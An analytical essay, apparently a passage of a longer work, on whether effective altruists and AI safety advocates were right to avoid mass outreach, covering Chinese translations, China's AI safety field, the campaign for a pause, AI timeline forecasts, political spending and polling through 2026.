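In China even the first stage may be risky. The Chinese reader wrote that the government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the reader that police monitored their activities, limited them to fewer than 20 people and sometimes harassed them. The reader did not know whether this was still true or would apply to EA. If it did, Todd's plan would reduce the risk of a wrong message but would not remove the risk of a ban, which would be harder to reverse.

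By January 2022 Todd had become more favourable to expansion. He stood by his arguments about China, Russia and Arabic-speaking countries, but thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with cultures closer to the West. He wished he had stressed the importance of reaching new languages by building a capable native-speaking team and investing heavily in it, and praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. He also thought EA was now better prepared for mass outreach and had perhaps already reached the easiest audiences in English-speaking countries.

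### *Human Compatible* in Chinese

In October 2020, a user of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, asked, "Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*?" In the book, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains why advanced AI might escape human control and how to prevent this. The user thought Chinese readers should have the book because China was investing heavily in AI.

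One cautious reply came from a writer who had spoken to someone in EA Hong Kong who followed Chinese translations. The writer quoted Todd on lock-in, censorship and the computer game, and thought these arguments "apply just as strongly to EA-style AI safety", but noted that Todd had preferred books for a niche audience to other written materials. The thread also included the practical suggestion that supporters might help by promising to buy 1,000 copies, since a translation usually happens because a local publisher buys the rights and hires a translator.

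In the end, the Chinese publisher CITIC published Russell's book as *AI新生*, with help from translation advisers. The chairperson of the Beijing Academy of AI and Huang Tiejun, a leading Chinese AI scientist, both endorsed it, according to a talk quoted in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?* Russell also held a public dialogue with Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's chairman, at its 2021 conference.

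The edition matched Todd's advice in important respects, since it was a long, careful text and experts helped with the language. Yet someone had used his argument against hasty mass outreach as a reason to hesitate over the edition. Aird makes a similar complaint, that people repeat the option-value argument without its qualifications. The endorsements show that the book reached influential scientists, but not what other readers took from it. In a later Forum notice, a user called gpcn credited the growing group of people working on China with helping to get *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, translated into Chinese. The user announced plans for more translations and still advised against broad, low-fidelity outreach.

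### China in 2025 and 2026

80,000 Hours has also kept its advice. Its guide has been updated to use Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in late 2025, and still calls efforts to build a broad EA community in China "likely unhelpful". Some members have been less cautious. A July 2024 post about bringing international high-school students in China into EA clubs links to *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*.

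AI safety work has grown much more visibly. The 2018 guide reported no known Chinese organisation that worked explicitly on long-term AI safety. A later page, 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, lists laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing that study the risks of advanced systems. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by the guide's co-author Brian Tse, tracks the research. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia's later counts as around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The comparison with 2024 is rough, since the counting method may have changed.

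The government has taken up some of the same concerns. Its 2025 AI governance framework acknowledged that humans might lose control of AI, and that AI could make the misuse of biological and other weapons more likely. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported on a third version of the framework and on a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control. But a major state-affiliated think tank gave that risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Beijing dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) adds that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, so officials who support "AI safety" may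 not mean what Western researchers mean by it.

The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that developers had published safety results for only 31 of them, nine by the time of launch, though companies may have run tests privately. DeepSeek has since gone further by commissioning Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), and it did not revise or veto the findings. Concordia staff also visited OpenAI in October 2026 to brief its employees, as Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*.

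None of this can show whether the caution of 2018 helped. AI became far more capable in those years, which gave Chinese scientists and officials reasons of their own to worry about it. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *My assessment of the Chinese AI safety* argues that China does not need EA in order to care about AI safety, and that importing the whole Western package would be "both unnecessary and detrimental". If that is right, mass outreach would have added little. A lack of official hostility would not settle the question either, since caution could have prevented a ban or a ban could have been unlikely all along.

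While avoiding publicity, EA's members translated books, ran a fellowship and built up expertise. Concordia's progress is better evidence that this work helped than that avoiding publicity did. Smaller countries would offer a fairer test, because some groups there sought press coverage early and others did not. Researchers could ask people in each country what they think effective altruism is, and see whether early publicity led to more misunderstandings or more committed members.

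## The dispute over public outreach on AI risk

Later in 2018, 80,000 Hours extended its warnings about China to work on any important, neglected problem. In *New article*, an announcement that October, its staff reasoned that the first people to work on a problem have an outsized influence on the field's reputation, on who joins it and on early decisions with lasting effects. The article itself, *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, describes six ways of setting back a cause. Staff have since revised it to cover FTX.

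80,000 Hours worries most about "fragile" fields. Such a field may lack a reputation or an expert consensus, its members may be unable to tell whether they are succeeding, or its opponents may be able to use one person's mistake against everyone in it. Global health is comparatively safe because it is large and widely accepted, and its results are often measurable. AI policy "might be the very riskiest" field that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests.

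A media campaign in such a field risks locking in an early message, as happened with earning to give. Fast growth is hard to reverse because doing so means firing people. New staff also need training and coordination that a small field can rarely supply. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that slow growth has big costs too, but thinks people more often overrate growth because its benefits are easier to see.

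The paper's warning about sensitive information is different. Someone who learns that a new technology could serve as a weapon may want to alert the public so that politicians act, but publicity can also alert people who would misuse the technology. Newcomers often can't tell which details are dangerous, and disclosure is nearly impossible to reverse. But most public warnings about AI contain no secrets, so the danger of publishing instructions for a weapon is no reason to avoid explaining why people might lose control of advanced AI.

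### Asking the advisers

Schubert and Garfinkel's post came up in March 2021 in a discussion of *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund* (Spartz, 2021), which announced a group that would look for promising ways to make AI safer and fund or start the best of them. Michael Aird, who criticised loose option-value arguments two years later, asked how the group would avoid harming the reputations and relationships of others in the field. He thought it important not to seem naive, slapdash or weird, but stressed that he was not telling the founders to stop. He listed four sources for his views, including the 80,000 Hours article and *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, and described them as generic rather than specific to AI safety.

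Kat Spartz, who replied under the name Kat Woods, wrote that she literally lost sleep over the possibility of doing harm. The year before, she had considered launching a different project and had consulted experts. Many liked the idea, but some were worried. The worried experts' reasons did not convince her, but she dropped the project because they had more experience. Aird approved of her decision, citing the unilateralist's curse. Spartz did not say what the project was, so readers could not judge whether the worried experts were right.

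Deferring in this way protects against the curse but can also block good projects. Suppose ten advisers each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a good project for a harmful one. If a single objection is enough to stop it, they will block it 65% of the time. If stopping it takes two objections, they will block it 26% of the time, and if it takes three, 7%. 80,000 Hours recommends giving up a project when "a significant minority" of informed people expect it to do significant harm, a rule that would block far fewer good projects than a single veto. But the calculation assumes that the advisers judge independently, and in a small field whose members read the same arguments, they may all make the same mistake.

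### The case for speaking up

Holly Elmore, who came to AI from animal advocacy, argued in 2023 that people in AI safety had neglected the public. Most of them did research, advised officials or worked inside AI companies. Elmore wanted others to pressure companies and politicians from outside, and to campaign for a global, indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI models until it was safe.

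Elmore thought the two approaches would help each other, as they had in animal welfare. The Humane League asks companies for reforms but also holds protests, and more radical activists break into farms and film the conditions. This pressure gives companies a reason to reach agreements with the moderates. Similarly, an AI company facing an angry public would find it harder to refuse outside safety testing. She pointed to the campaigns for women's suffrage and against drunk driving as successes, but admitted that it is hard to prove what causes social change.

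Elmore's slogan also addresses the worry that mass media garble complex ideas. "Align AI" takes a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean almost anything, but "pause AI" is hard to misunderstand in a harmful way. Campaigners can say what they want a law to achieve and leave the wording to legislators. But a memorable slogan is also hard to take back, and Elmore herself said a pause might backfire, though she judged the risk worth taking. If training methods kept improving while companies could not use more computing power, the first large training run after the pause might produce a sudden and dangerous jump in ability.

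Option value can also support Elmore's side. Building AI that nobody can control would be harder to reverse than any publicity campaign, and a pause would keep open the choice of whether to build it. Elmore also expected that delaying a campaign would close off options, because AI companies would shape public opinion unopposed and people would come to depend on AI and enjoy it. A pause might then be out of reach. She saw partisanship as the biggest danger of campaigning. If Donald Trump endorsed a pause, his opponents might reject it overnight. But she believed that AI would become a political issue whether or not she campaigned, and she proposed a broad coalition as partial protection.

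A LessWrong discussion from the same year, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, concerned the surge of interest that followed ChatGPT. The user who started it asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, writing accessible materials and making political contacts. One respondent, who organised a volunteer team producing introductory material, blamed a subculture with many thinkers and few doers, and said the thinkers had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Others recalled that many people had expected a lone genius to build powerful AI in a basement, so public opinion would hardly have mattered.

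A commenter with knowledge of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, blamed poor public communication on a lack of people. In about 2019, researchers there foresaw that the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps might clash once AI became a mainstream worry. They had specific ideas for reconciling the two camps, but no one had time to carry them out. A project to test public messages about existential risk failed for the same reason. The commenter still thought senior staff had used their time well, since people at the United Nations had read Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Another respondent disagreed that communication had gone badly, citing sympathetic newspaper coverage and British government funding as signs of success.

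The questioner mostly wanted preparation, which is easy to reverse. A group can draft explanations, test them on volunteers and train spokespeople without publishing anything. If a movement doesn't prepare while it waits for the right moment, it will have little ready when that moment comes.

Others feared in 2023 that the warnings had succeeded too early. A writer on the EA Forum, whose draft Ben Garfinkel had commented on, thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. The writer feared that by 2028 the public would have seen AI's benefits and some lesser harms, and predictions of extinction would look silly just as the danger approached. The writer advised campaigners to be open about the uncertain timing and to work with researchers who study AI's present harms. A commenter replied that AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people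 would remember the warnings as a false alarm. The writer called this a strong counterargument. Someone else was less sure, because people who benefit from AI and see no disaster may conclude that it is safe.

So far the public has not dismissed the warnings. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

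### How much time is left

Schubert and Garfinkel accept that keeping options open matters less when opportunities are short-lived. The case for waiting therefore depends on how soon AI will become so powerful that a public campaign would come too late.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. They wrote in November, after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping.

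The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its panel considered AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, said 2047.

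The definitions explain little of this gap, since beating top experts is a higher bar than beating 90th-percentile professionals. The dates of the forecasts matter more, because the panel answered in April and May, half a year before METR's estimate, and may have changed its mind since. The AI Futures Project could change its mind too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that two of its forecasters moved their dates back during 2025 and forward again in 2026. In August, even under its most aggressive model, there was less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer for November, and they have not settled why the model was wrong. Some outsiders are equally alarmed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6–12 months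 and wants a pause, though Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

The earlier numerical example shows how much depends on these dates. Suppose the strategy with a 60% chance of success is an irreversible campaign, and its organisers consider waiting until the end of 2027. If the only downside of waiting is the risk that AI overtakes people first, which would make the campaign worthless, they need the following chances of learning whether the campaign is a good idea to justify the delay.

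| Chance that AI makes the campaign worthless by the end of 2027 | Waiting wins if the chance of learning the truth is above |
|---|---|
| 2% (the expert panel's odds up to 2039, spread evenly) | 1% |
| 35% (AI Futures Project, low end) | 27% |
| 65% (AI Futures Project, high end) | 93% |

Different payoffs would change the thresholds but not their order. Almost any prospect of learning something justifies a year's delay on the panel's dates, but on the AI Futures Project's dates the organisers would need to know quite specifically what they were waiting to find out. A bad campaign would still be bad on short timelines, which also leave less time to pass a law or to repair the damage if the campaign goes wrong.

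### Who else is shaping opinion

People who stay silent leave the debate to others, who were spending heavily in 2026. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised more than $50 million to support candidates with "pro-AI" policies. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as donors to Leading the Future. Another group, Build American AI, advertised a list of more than 500,000 supporters. Transformer found that the group had spent at least half a million dollars on ads to build that list.

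The industry was divided. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which raises political money for the AI safety side, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. By 6 November, Gage counted $44.4 million in spending by safety groups and populist critics of the industry, against $27.9 million by the industry's allies. Elmore had predicted that companies would control the story if safety advocates stayed quiet. Her prediction wasn't tested, because the advocates spoke up, but the industry's spending shows that it was willing to try to control the story.

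Her fear that people would grow too fond of AI to restrict it has some support. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 40% of frequent users felt more hopeful than anxious about AI and 26% felt more anxious than hopeful. Among people who rarely or never used it, 11% were more hopeful and 58% more anxious. Using AI may make people less afraid of it, or less fearful people may use it more. Either way, 62% of the frequent users wanted more regulation.

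AI would probably have become a political issue even if nobody had warned of extinction. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and voters went against the industry in 40 of them. This weakens the argument for silence, because campaigners cannot keep a subject apolitical by staying out of the news once other people are fighting over it. It also limits how much credit or blame campaigners deserve, a point Aird made about issues that would have become prominent anyway.

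### Partisanship and protest

American polls from autumn 2026 consistently show that Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, though the gap depends on the question. Navigator Research asked about regulation. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults on the pace of development, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers how serious the risks seem to people.

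| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 56% | 61% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | not given | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 45% | 29% |

Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. Asked whom they trusted on AI, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither, although Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage the same month. The parties are more likely to split over slowing AI down if that means falling behind other countries. Respondents to the Politico poll that Goddard relays disagreed about this, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A campaign for human control could therefore appeal to both parties more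 easily than one for a pause, at least if Americans think China will not pause too.

Political views may matter less elsewhere. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk, or knew more about it, were more likely to support regulation, while political ideology made no significant difference.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the wins partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. That is compatible with Hashim's view, since a loyal Democrat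 can call AI a major factor without having considered voting Republican.

Hashim thinks the result made strong AI legislation much more likely. Democrats need few Republican votes, and members of Congress have less reason to fear the industry's committees after Leading the Future lost the only competitive race it entered that night. The safety side's committees did well, but in a Democratic landslide that is weak evidence that their money made a difference. President Trump would still have to sign any law. If one party passes strict rules over the other's objections, AI safety could get the kind of partisan label Schubert and Garfinkel warned about, even though its supporters got what they wanted.

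*Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023) drew on the history of protests against genetically modified crops. It concluded that a pause would be hard to win in the short run because AI campaigners had no political allies. Three years later, they have potential allies in Congress, most of them apparently in one party.

Protest might also discredit the cause. *Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the argument that a sizeable part of the public regards activists as harmful by default. Research on other movements partly supports this. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies in which participants considered disruptive climate activists more immoral than moderate ones and supported their group less. But in experiments on protests over racial justice, abortion and climate change,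 with British, American and Polish participants, disliking the protesters did not reduce support for their demands. Most people already had opinions on those subjects, whereas someone who first hears of AI risk from a disruptive protest may find it harder to judge the message separately from the protesters.

A single person can also do damage in public outreach. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist, reportedly a senior member of the group Stop AI, allegedly made a threat. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that Stop AI and another group, PauseAI, condemned violence. Americans' support for regulation has risen since December 2025, so protest has not visibly turned them against the cause, but these polls did not establish what they think of the campaigners.

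### Campaigns or AI's own progress?

In December 2025, 7% of Americans placed AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to address. Navigator Research found 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. The steepest rise came shortly before an election in which AI groups spent tens of millions of dollars. But AI was also improving quickly in those months, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

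People's reasons for concern give a little evidence of where it came from. Asked for their top two worries, 44% of respondents picked safety and security, which ranged from scams and cyberattacks to AI threatening humanity. The economy and effects on society, such as fake content and students failing to learn, each drew 35%. Most of these are problems people could meet at work, at school or in ordinary news, without hearing from anyone in AI safety.

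The events of 2023 support the same conclusion. Years of writing about AI risk had reached few ordinary people before ChatGPT, and interest then surged within months. But earlier work affected who was ready for the surge. One participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* had expected it, moved from technical research to outreach during 2022, and held back a finished paper until GPT-4's release. Another credited two decades of groundwork with making extinction risk a respectable concern among leading researchers.

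Progress in AI probably determined when the public began to worry, while outreach influenced which explanations and proposals were available by then. The evidence for outreach's influence is mostly testimony from people who did it. Campaigners could test this influence by showing their messages to a random half of a sample, then asking everyone some weeks later what they think of AI and the campaigners, and which party they trust.
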